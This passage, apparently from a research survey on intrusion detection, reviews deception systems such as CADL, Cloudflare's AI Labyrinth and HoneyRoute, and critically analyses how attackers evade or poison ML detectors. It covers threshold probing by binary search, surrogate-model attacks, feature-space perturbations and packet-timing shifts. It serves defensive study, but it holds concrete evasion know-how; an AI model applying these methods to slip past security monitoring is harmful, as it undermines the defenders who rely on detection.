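*Adaptive Deception Framework with Behavioral Analysis for Enhanced Cybersecurity Defense* (Alzahrani, 2025) describes CADL, a system that combines a detector with graded deception. CADL profiles each attacker by the timing of requests, then escalates from silent observation through fake vulnerabilities and delays to full isolation. The main result is a detection rate of 99.88% on CIC-IDS2017.

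That number is the accuracy of the detector alone, which averages the outputs of several standard classifiers. Alzahrani shuffled the flows, trained on 70%, and tested on 50,000 of the rest. The detector caught 9,777 of 9,785 attacks and flagged 51 of 40,215 benign flows. Alzahrani also used part of the test data to choose the threshold, and the dataset has the flaws described under laboratory tests. The test does not measure deception, because the traffic was recorded in 2017 and the attackers in it could not respond to the 2025 system's decoys.

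Some of the other figures do not fit the described test. Alzahrani lists 583 web attacks, but by Engelen and colleagues' counts, 50,000 flows drawn at random from CIC-IDS2017 should include only about 38. For comparison, Alzahrani reports that Snort had an accuracy and a detection rate of 71.2% each and a false positive rate of 8.7%. On a test set in which a fifth of the flows are attacks, that detection rate and false positive rate would give an accuracy of about 87%, so the Snort results probably come from somewhere else. The 71.2% figure also appears in the paper's summary of earlier research.

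Alzahrani calls 1,300 false alarms per million requests manageable for analysts. If the system automatically deceived each flagged sender, as designed, those 1,300 legitimate requests would receive fake content or delays. Alzahrani acknowledges that nobody has tested the detector against deliberate evasion or on another dataset.

### Decoy pages for crawlers

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth diverts suspected AI crawlers to decoy pages. AI companies send crawlers to collect text for training their models, and some ignore a website's request not to be crawled. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), blocking such crawlers alerts their operators, who then change their methods. AI Labyrinth instead adds hidden links to the pages it serves them. These links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance about real scientific facts unrelated to the site.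 The crawler wastes time and computing power on them. Cloudflare treats any visitor that goes four links deep as very likely a bot and uses these visits to train its detection models.

According to the announcement, AI crawlers send more than 50 billion requests a day to Cloudflare's network, just under 1% of all the requests it receives. The announcement doesn't report how many crawlers were trapped, how many resources they wasted, or how the detection models perform with and without the new data. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's documentation page, *AI Labyrinth*, still offers the feature and explains that customers who block AI bots benefit from the records of trapped crawlers, but it gives no results either. Cloudflare has therefore published no measurement to support its claim that the feature greatly reduces what crawlers can collect.

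The design also limits what the models can learn. Only suspected crawlers see the links, so the trap can confirm a suspicion or reveal a new pattern among the suspects, but it cannot catch a crawler that the detector has already classified as human.

### Recognising a decoy

Cloudflare acknowledges that bots now look for hidden links, and plans to make its decoy pages fit better into each site. Intruders on a high-interaction decoy have more to examine. For example, HoneyDOC's monitoring software runs inside the decoy, where an intruder with full control can look for it, and Fan and colleagues do not address how to hide it.

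HoneyRoute comes closest to measuring whether an attacker would notice the decoy. Jin sent 300 benign requests to the decoy and asked a language model whether each reply meant the same as the real service's reply. The replies matched in 92.9% of the cases that could be judged. Adding a fake password to every reply as bait lowered the match rate to 7.6%. Adding it only to replies to suspicious requests, in more natural wording, brought the rate back to 88.9%. The 7.6% figure is unreliable, since swapping the order of the two replies raised it to about 80%. The test also used benign requests, although the decoy is meant to answer malicious ones. Jin did not test attackers who set out to find the decoy, which they could do by sending the same request from two accounts and comparing the replies.

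Anjum, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Role-Based Deception in Enterprise Networks*, accept that the attacker may know about the deception and try to make that knowledge useless. Their attacker controls a switch inside a company and wants to find the computers of administrators or executives. Their system, HoneyRoles, creates fake computers that connect to the same servers as the real ones at similar rates. With *r* real and *h* fake computers in a role, the attacker picks a real one with probability *r*/(*r* + *h*), or 25% with 5 real and 15 fake computers. Tampering with a fake connection raises an alarm.

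The formula holds only if fake and real traffic look the same. Anjum and colleagues leave open whether a classifier could tell the two apart, and argue that an attacker on a switch has little computing power. But they also say that such an attacker can forward the collected data for analysis elsewhere.

If an attacker recognises a honey-patch decoy, the real server is still as safe as with an ordinary patch, and the defender loses only the rest of the recording. Recognition does more harm when the detector's score is the only barrier, because the attacker learns that the request was flagged and can try another version.

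### Legitimate users in the decoy

When a detector diverts traffic to a decoy, some of the visitors may be legitimate users. Fan and colleagues write in their 2017 survey that a decoy never gives false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, but this no longer holds once a detector sends people there. Suppose that 9% of requests are malicious, as in Jin's production data, and that the router diverts 92% of them along with 7% of legitimate requests. Then about 43% of the requests in the decoy come from legitimate users. Jin writes that nothing changes for benign clients, but the false diversions in the same paper contradict this.

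A faithful decoy reduces the harm to a misdirected user, who usually gets an equivalent answer, though the system records the conversation and treats it as an attacker's. With the selective bait, 39% of the 300 benign production requests would have triggered a fake password in the reply. Other designs avoid more of this harm. AI Labyrinth adds invisible links to the real page, so a person mistaken for a crawler still sees the site as usual. Honey-patches divert traffic when a security check fails. Neither method is easy to apply to a detector that classifies whole flows.

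### Misleading the detector through the decoy

Automatic labeling treats everything in a decoy session as an attack. An attacker who knows this could trigger a honey-patch on purpose and then imitate an ordinary customer. The system would label the whole session "attack", and after enough such sessions the detector would start flagging real customers. Attackers can also use disposable tools in the decoy and save their real ones for later. Araujo and colleagues expect attackers to use their real tools in a honey-patch decoy because they believe the break-in has succeeded, but the experiments did not test this, since the scripted attackers had no other tools to withhold.

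None of these researchers tested deliberate poisoning through a decoy. Araujo and colleagues store recordings outside the decoy so that an intruder cannot alter them, but this does not help if the recorded behaviour was itself misleading. The detector that Ayoade and colleagues use for new types of attack keeps whichever classifiers do best on the latest data. If that data comes from poisoned sessions, the detector favours classifiers that learned the wrong patterns.

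AI Labyrinth has a similar weakness, because a crawler's operator could post the decoy links publicly and lure real people to them. Most of these people would probably leave after one page, so Cloudflare's test, which looks for visitors who go four links deep, would not flag them.

Jin's safeguard is more general. A new version of the router goes into service only if its accuracy and detection rate stay above set minimums and its false positive rate stays below a maximum. This can stop poisoned data from causing obvious damage, provided the check uses data from outside the decoy. The check also needs enough data. With only the 42 benign requests in Jin's main test, a poisoned router that wrongly diverted one extra request in fifty would show no additional error about 43% of the time.

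## What theory says about evading and probing a detector

Most of the attackers in the laboratory and decoy experiments followed a script. An attacker who adapts must find a change to the traffic that brings the detector's score below the threshold while the attack still works. Stating this search problem mathematically shows what makes it hard and how much the detector's responses help the attacker.

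### Evasion as a constrained search

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general form. Let *z* be the real traffic and φ the software that turns it into features, so that *x* = φ(*z*). The attacker applies a sequence of changes *T* to the traffic in order to

minimise *s*(φ(*T*(*z*))), subject to constraints on *T*(*z*),

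where *s* is the detector's score. The attack succeeds if the result is below the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues developed the idea for Android malware, but their four families of constraints carry over to networks.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make automatically. An intruder can add or delay packets but cannot rewrite the server's replies. *Preserved semantics* means the attack must still work after the changes. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests that the changed version must pass. For a password guess, the test might be that the server still checks the password and answers. *Plausibility* means a person who inspects the result would accept it as normal. *Robustness to preprocessing* means the changes survive any processing of the traffic before it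 reaches the classifier. If a firewall reassembles fragmented packets first, an evasion that depends on fragmentation fails.

An attacker can calculate an ideal change δ to the features, but no formula turns the desired feature values back into packets. The attacker must find real traffic that comes close, and satisfying the constraints on real traffic changes other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, η, so the classifier receives *x* + δ + η instead of *x* + δ.

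The password-guessing flow from the first section shows the effect. Suppose the attacker thinks the detector treats small packets as suspicious and wants to raise the mean size from 186 bytes to 400. Five filler packets of 1,400 bytes would raise the mean to 411. But if the server sends a 60-byte acknowledgement for every two filler packets, and one for the odd packet at the end, the mean falls to 376 and the attacker needs a sixth filler packet.

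| Feature | Original flow | What the attacker wants | Flow with six filler packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size | 186 bytes | 400 bytes | 409 bytes |
| Packets | 22 | 22 | 31 |
| Bytes | 4,100 | 4,100 | 12,680 |
| Duration at the same pace | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Similar connections in the past minute | 140 | 140 | 140 |

No traffic could match the third column, because 22 packets with a mean of 400 bytes contain 8,800 bytes. The classifier in the earlier example gave the original flow a score of 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90. Before the logistic function is applied, these values correspond to a weighted sum of 3.48 and a limit of 2.20. If the larger packets lowered the sum by 1.5, the score would fall to 0.88 and the flow would pass. But if the extra bytes also added 0.4 to the sum, the score would be 0.915 and the detector would still flag the flow. With other weights,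 the side effects could have helped the attacker.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can evade a detector only if an evasion exists in feature space, within the limits that constraints on real objects place on features. Such an object is guaranteed to exist if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature values in reality. Images come close to meeting this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but traffic does not. Ennaji and colleagues write in their survey that results from images do not simply transfer to intrusion detection because its features have complex dependencies and limits on their values.

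The search also becomes harder, because feature extraction for traffic involves counting, grouping and truncating, and has no useful gradient. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input affects the score. Attackers can instead mutate real traffic and keep the changes that help, or use the gradient only as a rough guide. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* describes a tool for operators that combines adversarial machine learning with a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions, so that it generates test inputs that correspond to possible traffic.

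### What a realistic attacker knows and can do

The search assumes that the attacker can learn the score, or at least the verdict. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ask how often this is true. Their attacker already controls a machine inside an organisation's network and wants to spread without raising an alarm. They describe such an attacker by five "powers":

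| Power over | Possible forms | What Apruzzese and colleagues consider realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read, write or no access | None |
| Feature set | Full, partial or no knowledge | Partial, because experts can guess common features |
| Detection model | Full, partial or no knowledge | None, because the model runs on a well-protected machine |
| Verdicts (the "oracle") | Unlimited, limited or no feedback | None, or a little at high cost |
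| Depth of manipulation | Real traffic or the features themselves | Real traffic |

To alter the features directly, an attacker would have to compromise the software that extracts them, and someone who controls the detector has easier ways to get past it. Yet only five of the 39 attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues list from the literature up to March 2021 alter real traffic. Several others assume that the attacker can get unlimited verdicts from the detector.

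Apruzzese and colleagues see two obstacles to using a detector as an oracle. The probes may set off other defences, so the attacker has to send only a few, spread over days or weeks. The verdicts are also hard to obtain, because alerts stay with the security staff. They identify three ways around the second obstacle. The detector may block traffic automatically, which reveals its verdict, the attacker may break into its console, or the organisation may use a commercial product that the attacker can buy and test in private. They consider the console route unlikely. Buying and testing the product takes money, knowledge of which one the target uses, and a realistic copy of the target's network.

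This model fits an intruder facing a detector that only raises alerts. It probably understates the feedback available to someone flooding a public service from outside, who can see blocks and diversions. Apruzzese and colleagues also regard poisoning as unrealistic without access to the training data, since attackers cannot check whether the detector trained on their traffic. But an attacker does not need that access when a detector learns from blackholing requests or decoy sessions, although the effect of such poisoning remains uncertain.

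### Probing as a source of information

An attacker learns more from a detector's verdicts when they are clear. Suppose a detector blocks a source that opens too many connections per hour. The threshold is fixed somewhere between 0 and 1,000, and the sender sees at once whether a probe was blocked. The attacker tries 500. If the probe passes, the threshold is higher, and the attacker tries 750 next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers it is no wider than one unit. In general, finding a threshold among *N* possible positions takes log₂ *N* answers, rounded up. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information.

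Blocking the sender's address makes each "yes" expensive. With *n* probes and at most *b* blocks, an attacker can tell apart at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *b*)

positions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An attacker with a single address has to creep up from the bottom and may need 999 probes. With two addresses, 45 probes are enough, with three 19, and with five 11. Address blocking therefore hardly slows an attacker who has even a handful of addresses.

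Delayed verdicts slow the attacker's search. If each verdict takes a day, ten successive probes take ten days. The attacker can save time by sending more probes at once. Nine evenly spaced probes divide the range into ten parts, so three daily rounds of nine are enough, and a single round of 999 could finish the search in one day. This works only if the attacker can match verdicts to probes. If an analyst reacts to a whole batch with one response, the attacker learns only a single yes or no from it, and the search again takes ten days.

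Answers can also be wrong, for example when a lost packet looks like a block. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong at random, each answer carries 1 − *H*(*e*) bits, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). If 10% are wrong, each carries 0.53 bits, and the search needs about 19 answers instead of 10. If 40% are wrong, it needs about 340.

An operator can create such noise on purpose by randomising the threshold. Suppose the detector draws a new threshold for every flow, uniformly at random from a band 100 units wide. Near the middle of the band, moving a probe by one unit changes its chance of being blocked by one percentage point. Estimating that chance to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 10,000 probes.

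That thousandfold increase exaggerates the protection, because an evader only needs a setting that nearly always passes, not the middle of the band. After 29 passes in a row at one setting, the attacker can be 95% confident that the detector blocks at most 10% of such flows, and 299 passes lower that limit to 1%. The band does force the attacker to stay near its bottom, up to 50 units below its middle, but it also makes the detector block some harmless flows that a fixed threshold in the middle would have let through.

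An attacker learns nothing from a convincing decoy's replies about whether a probe was diverted, even by repeating the probe. The search described above would record ten passes and put the threshold at the top of the range. This protection weakens quickly if the decoy is imperfect. If one in five diverted sessions exposes the decoy, 11 diverted sessions at the same setting have a more than 90% chance of revealing the diversion. A flooder who can check whether the real service is still reachable does not need the reply.

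### Where the calculation fails

Real detectors use many features, which can greatly increase the number of answers an attacker needs. If the decision boundary is a flat surface in 40 dimensions, 40 points on it determine the surface, and finding them at ten answers each takes roughly 400 answers. A curved boundary takes many more. An attacker who wants to copy the model has to map the boundary, but one who only wants to evade it needs to find a single gap, which may take far fewer answers.

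The halving strategy also assumes that the feature is monotone, so that a higher value always makes the flow more suspicious. Decision trees can break this rule. XGBoost, for example, partly recovered as Atif and Ali altered the attacks more strongly. The strategy may then find only one of several crossing points. The attacker also cannot always set a feature exactly, because changes have side effects and a router that samples packets gives the detector only a rough count. Retraining moves the threshold during a slow search. The probes may also look suspicious, which some defences exploit.

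The calculation can also understate what an attacker can do without verdicts, because general knowledge of how detectors summarise traffic helps even before the first probe. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, found that an attacker who received no verdicts could still reduce detection on industrial networks, though only for some kinds of flow.

### Certified robustness

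A defender would like to prove that no small change to a flow can alter the verdict. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved the standard result in 2019, gives such a proof for any classifier. The system makes many copies of a flow's features, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, classifies them all and takes the majority verdict. If the majority class wins with probability *p* > ½, the verdict cannot change as long as the total change to the features is shorter than

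*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and length means the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes. The reason is that moving the flow by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*, and the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the winning share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half until *d* reaches *R*.

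*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies. Because 200 votes only estimate *p*, it uses a lower limit on *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all 200 copies agree, the limit is 0.966 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.83 = 0.456, the largest this set-up can certify. If 180 agree, the limit is about 0.82 and the radius is 0.23. If 110 agree, the limit is below one half, and the classifier abstains.

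Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as ports and the sizes of outgoing packets. These make up 14 of the 25 features in the version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used in the tests. One language model abstained on 68% of the test flows with noise on every feature, and on 8% with noise on only those 14. Much of this gap arose because Li had trained the model on noise in the same 14 features. When a second copy was trained with noise on all features, the advantage of limiting noise to the 14 shrank on that dataset from 72 percentage points of certified accuracy (the share of flows with a correct verdict and a large enough radius) to 19. Averaged over three datasets and two models, adding noise to a random choice of features worked about as well as adding it to the attacker-controlled ones. Training on noisy examples mattered more than the choice of features. It raised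 certified accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 14 to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, to between 68 and 76%. Each dataset contributed only 120 to 168 test flows.

Ordinary smoothing gives every feature the same radius, which suits pixels better than a mixture of durations, counts and packet sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, let the amount of noise differ between features. Their system multiplies standard Gaussian noise by a weight *w*ᵢ for feature *i*, so the radius for that feature alone becomes

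*r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢΦ⁻¹(*p*).

If *p* is 0.90, a sensitive feature with weight 0.1 has a radius of 0.13 and an insensitive one with weight 2 has a radius of 2.56. The certified region is an ellipse instead of a circle, so an attacker who changes one feature by its full radius cannot change the other without leaving the region.

BARS learns the weights in two steps. It first adjusts the shape of the noise so that noisy copies gather near the decision boundary, moving copies on the wrong side back and copies on the right side outwards. It then scales all the weights together to maximize the average certified radius. Wang and colleagues tested it on Kitsune, on CADE, which detects kinds of traffic missing from its training data, and on ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes. On all three, BARS certified larger regions than existing methods, and it took 99% less time on average than methods that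 compute exact guarantees.

For Kitsune and CADE, however, BARS does not certify traffic that the detector has already flagged, on the grounds that such traffic lies far from the boundary. With Kitsune, the certificate therefore covers only whether a "benign" verdict is stable. This can help an operator find doubtful cases, but an attacker evading detection tries to change the verdict from flagged to benign.

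### From a radius back to packets

A certified radius is meaningful for images because two images a small distance apart look alike. A malicious flow only has to work, whether or not it resembles its original version, and the attacker may be able to change its features a lot easily. In the example, adding six filler packets tripled the flow's bytes and took almost no effort. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore argue that a limit on the size of the feature change matters less for attacks with real objects than for attacks on images.

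Some changes that are easy for an attacker to make are always large. A TCP flag is either absent (0) or present (1), so changing one moves the features by a distance of 1, more than twice the largest radius that Li can certify with σ = 0.25. An attacker who can set a flag can therefore move outside the certified radius. Li treats the certificate as cautious for flags because nobody can change a flag by less than a whole step, but that reasoning holds only inside the radius.

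Small changes to many features also add up. If an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05, the total distance can reach 0.05√14 = 0.19 with 14 features and 0.05√25 = 0.25 with 25. The flow with 180 matching votes, whose radius was 0.23, therefore has a guarantee with 14 features but not with 25. Li reports that between 55% and 100% of the test flows in two datasets had a correct verdict and a radius large enough for this attacker. It is unclear how many packets a change of 0.05 represents. Li describes a scaling in which adding or removing one packet changes a feature by at most 0.0001, which would make 0.05 at least 500 packets, but also says that the experiments scaled features by their standard deviations.

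Inserted packets cause a further problem for classifiers that read a flow as a sequence. Suppose the first four packets have 120, 80, 400 and 60 bytes. Padding each by 20 bytes moves the sequence a distance of 40. Inserting one 100-byte packet at the front changes it to 100, 120, 80 and 400, a distance of 469, because every later packet shifts by one place. Yan, Liu and colleagues argue in *CertTA* that earlier certificates fall short because real attackers combine padding and delays with dummy packets. Their method includes all three kinds of change when it generates the noisy copies, and it gave stronger guarantees than existing methods in tests on six traffic classifiers and two datasets.

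The certified region may also contain feature values that no traffic can produce, which makes the guarantee stricter than necessary. By the first result of Pierazzi and colleagues, if no permitted feature change evades the classifier, no real evasion is possible. A certificate establishes this only if its region contains all the feature values that the attacker's modified traffic could have. The certificate also applies to wrong verdicts, so if the smoothed classifier mistakes an attack for ordinary traffic, the certificate guarantees that small changes will not correct the mistake.

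## Attack experiments against learned detectors

To test evasion, many researchers edit the feature values of recorded flows and give the edited values to the classifier. Others alter the packets in a recording and recompute the features. A few send altered traffic over a live connection, where the other side has to respond and the attack has to work. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLAA*, warn that attacks copied from computer vision can make network traffic invalid. An operator may therefore learn little about the packets that could reach the network from a high success rate on edited feature values.

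### Changing only the numbers

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) aims to attack a detector without querying it for verdicts. The target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker, who knows neither the model nor its features, sends traffic with small random variations and watches five indirect signs of the detector's reaction: response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. Statistical tests then identify when one of these signs changed abruptly and which traffic features best explain the change. The tests identified duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. After the researchers shifted these features, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%.

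An outsider can time a server's replies, which an inline detector may slow down, but normally cannot read the processor load or memory use of a machine inside the target's network. An intruder who can read those may be able to read the alerts as well. The probing also took more than the "minimal interaction" that Ennaji and colleagues describe. Their measurement series run to 5,000 points, and their algorithm takes one measurement for each packet it injects.

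Their final step adds an amount to each feature separately, which can produce contradictory values. The password-guessing flow from the first section had 22 packets in 1.9 seconds, or 11.6 packets per second. Raising each of the three numbers by 10% gives 24.2 packets, 2.09 seconds and 12.7 packets per second. But 24.2 packets in 2.09 seconds is still 11.6 packets per second, so no real flow could have these values.

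The drop in accuracy also reflects both missed attacks and added false alarms. Recall fell from 97% to 44% and precision from 97% to 48%. If the detector had only missed more attacks, then for every 100 attacks it would have caught 44 and still raised 3 false alarms, for a precision of about 94%. It must therefore have started flagging many benign flows too, probably because the algorithm altered every flow in the test data. Real attackers can alter only their own traffic, so the fall in recall is the better measure of evasion.

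Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, added a useful control to an experiment of this kind. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. It uses labelled example rows supplied by the user to classify new rows without further training. Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, against XGBoost on flows from CIC-IDS2017 and from N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from household devices, some of them infected with malware such as Mirai.

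Each attack trained a small neural network to imitate the detector's probabilities, searched for harmful changes on this surrogate, and applied them to the real detector. No feature could move by more than a set fraction ε of its standard deviation, and the control was random noise within the same limit. At the most favourable ε for each detector, the share of CIC-IDS2017 flows whose verdict changed was 35 to 39 percentage points higher with the optimised changes than with noise. On N-BaIoT it was 51 to 54 points higher.

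The noise control matters most for TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017, with ε at 0.5, the optimised attack beat noise by only 0.6 points. The attack's high success rate at that setting therefore reflects TabICL's sensitivity to almost any disturbance of that size. Without the control, that success would have been attributed to the attack's optimisation.

These rates count any changed verdict, including a benign flow that the detector now flags, so they are not pure evasion rates. Nassiri and colleagues removed seven features of CIC-IDS2017 because each could separate attacks from benign traffic with more than 97% accuracy. This guards against shortcuts, but four of the seven describe packets from the server, which an attacker has little power to change, so the remaining detector may rely more on features that the attacker controls. Nassiri and colleagues let the attack alter every remaining feature and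 did not check whether any traffic could produce the result. They therefore describe their evasion results as a weakness of the models, not as proof that an attacker could generate such traffic.

### Why some models fail more than others

In the Nassiri experiment, XGBoost and TabPFN-2.5 were about equally vulnerable, but Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between model types in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They compared a random forest, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along its input. They used 1.23 million flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic recorded from connected devices.

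They used two attacks that require full knowledge of a neural network. The fast gradient sign method changes all features at once:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the classifier's error, so each feature moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps (40 in this study) and keeps the total change to each feature within ε. A random forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked it with flows they had altered to fool the CNN.

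Without an attack, the forest was the most accurate model, at 99.98%. Under the one-step attack with ε = 0.01, its accuracy fell to about 27%, while the CNN kept 95.5% and the LSTM was in between. Labeling every flow benign would also give about 27% accuracy, because that is the share of benign flows in the dataset.

Raj and colleagues attribute this difference between decision trees and neural networks to the shape of the decision boundary. A tiny change can push a flow across one of a tree's fixed cut-offs, whereas a neural network combines many features smoothly. For example, if a score is a weighted sum of 30 features and each weight has magnitude 1, changing every feature by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.3.

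The forest's failure may be due as much to the size of the change as to the shape of its decision boundary. Raj and colleagues measured features in standard deviations, and a few enormous flows can make the standard deviation of a traffic feature very large. If the standard deviation of the packet count is 1,000, then ε = 0.01 amounts to 10 packets. That is negligible for a flood, but it turns a two-packet port scan into a flow of 12 packets or minus 8. A tree that separates scans from other traffic at three packets would classify the 12-packet flow differently. In this example the forest has not failed under a minimal disturbance, because the altered flow is either very different from the original or impossible.

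Their 30 features also include the flow's identifier, source port and timestamp. Researchers who record such datasets usually run each attack at a set time, so a forest can score almost perfectly by learning the schedule. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would shift a flow by 14 minutes, which could move it into another attack's time slot. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the forest's reliance on timestamps and not from the type of model.

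Vulnerability also differed between types of attack. The F1 score for detecting scans and other reconnaissance fell by up to 78%, while the score for password guessing fell by 0.04% under similar changes. Raj and colleagues also used a measure called CLEVER to estimate the smallest change that would alter a verdict, with scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance and above 8.0 for password guessing. An average over all attacks would hide this difference, which matters because defenders would most like to catch intruders during reconnaissance.

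Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for hostile environments and describe an inverse relation between ordinary accuracy and robustness, though their three models are too few to establish one. Their result agrees with Atif and Ali's evasion test, in which XGBoost lost much more performance than the neural network RoBERTa. By contrast, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, assume that deep learning is more vulnerable than conventional methods such as random forests. They give its resource demands and need for labelled data as further reasons to prefer conventional methods on small devices.

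### Attacking a copy

A surrogate lets the attacker search in private and also supplies a gradient when the real detector has none, as with the forest. An altered flow that fools the surrogate often fools the real detector too, a property called transferability.

Nassiri and colleagues report that their surrogates agreed with the originals on 98 to 99% of unaltered flows. This is weaker evidence of a close copy than it appears, because two classifiers that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of flows even if they make entirely different mistakes. An attacker needs the surrogate to match the original near the decision boundary, where ordinary test flows are scarce. The success of the transferred attack is better evidence that the surrogate was close enough.

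The information available for building a copy of the detector varies widely. Nassiri and colleagues used the detector's probabilities, which someone sending traffic to a network never sees. A review by Ennaji and colleagues describes a 2024 attack by Yan and colleagues that used only whether each sample passed and had an average success rate above 75% against eight detectors. The review also describes how Qiu and colleagues trained a copy of Kitsune to find the most important features before altering packets.

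The attacker in Debicha and colleagues' work is an outsider who sends no probes. The attacker studies a target network of connected devices through public sources, sets up a similar network and trains a surrogate on its traffic. The attack relies on the surrogate resembling a detector that the attacker has never seen and that was trained on a different network's data. This is a strong assumption because detectors can perform badly on networks they weren't trained on, though an inaccurate surrogate can still be useful if it has learned the same patterns as the detector.

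They also sort the features by how much control the attacker has:

| Control | Features |
|---|---|
| Direct | Flow duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Indirect, through the features above | Total packets, total bytes, packets per second |
| None | Packets and bytes received, protocol, ports |

Because the direct features determine the indirect ones, the altered flow cannot have the contradictory rates of the previous example. The last row is only approximately right, because a sender can usually choose the source port, and in the earlier example with filler packets, the server's acknowledgements added three packets to the reply. Debicha and colleagues report that altered traffic evaded the detectors, and that an additional classifier trained to recognise such traffic caught most of it.

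Searching for changes to malicious flows during an attack takes computing power and time. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) reduce both per flow by training a software agent in advance to alter malicious flows until a surrogate detector lets them through. The agent needs no further optimisation during the attack, but it still depends on traffic that the attacker has already collected from the target network.

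### Moving packets in a recording

Some attacks change only the timing of packets. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji and colleagues exploit the way many detectors divide time into windows. Their detector computes five features for each flow in every two-second window: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the time the packets span, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. If a packet arrives 1.9 seconds into one window, a delay of 0.2 seconds moves it into the next. This changes the features of both windows, although the flow has the same packets in the same order. The researchers call the resulting distorted picture a phantom state.

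The attacker sends no probes and needs no model of ordinary traffic, but has to guess where the windows begin and end. Ennaji and colleagues argue that this is feasible because common tools use only a few window lengths. They moved a packet only if the necessary shift was smaller than the flow's own variation in timing, and never by more than a fixed limit. They applied the attack to recordings of 14 kinds of attack from two collections, ToN-IoT and DataSense. Some of the results for shifts of up to one second were:

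| Recorded attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, denial of service from many machines | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service from many machines | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Share of detected attack windows that the detector no longer flagged.)

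The first and last rows differ because their traffic differs. The DataSense attack holds connections open with occasional packets instead of flooding the target, so a small shift in timing can change a window completely. The timing attack hardly changes a window that contains many packets.

Some of the success in the first row comes from windows that the attacker emptied. Suppose a slow attack puts one packet in each of ten windows, and the attacker moves every second packet into the previous window. Five windows now contain two packets and five contain none. Empty windows produce no records, so counting them as evasions gives a success rate of 50%, even if the detector flags all five remaining windows. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge this and also calculate success for the remaining windows alone.

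In the experiments by Ennaji and colleagues, the neural network was usually the most vulnerable model, the reverse of what Raj and colleagues found. Ennaji and colleagues treat this ranking as tentative, partly because their neural network was less accurate before the attacks. The two results need not conflict, because the attacks differed. A small change to every feature is likely to cross some tree's cut-off, whereas moving a few packets changes only some features and may not push any of them past a cut-off. A ranking of models under one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to their ranking under another.

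Larger shifts in packet timing worked better but were easier to notice. Averaged over all the recorded attacks, shifts of up to one second moved 78% of packets to another window, compared with 9% for shifts of up to a tenth of a second. With the one-second limit, 34% of the attacked backdoor traffic got past a combination of four timing monitors, compared with 84% with the smaller limit.

Ennaji and colleagues edited the timestamps in recordings, so no victim ever responded to the shifted packets. A one-second delay probably does not harm a slow attack, but sending a packet earlier may be impossible if it answers a reply that has not yet arrived.

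*TANTRA* (2021) describes an earlier attack that changes only the timing of packets. A neural network learns the usual gaps between packets from a capture of the target network's benign traffic, and the attacker then spaces the malicious packets in the same way. Ennaji and colleagues report an average evasion rate of 99.99% over eight attacks against KitNET (the set of autoencoders inside Kitsune), a separate autoencoder and an isolation forest, which looks for outliers. The attacker doesn't need to see the detector's verdicts, but normally has to be inside the network to capture the traffic.

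### Traffic that has to work

*TANTRA* also criticizes previous work for a flaw that applies to most of these experiments. Han and colleagues changed the timing of malicious traffic and added dummy packets, but they prepared all the traffic in advance and never connected to a target. Such an attack cannot adjust when the target responds late or unexpectedly.

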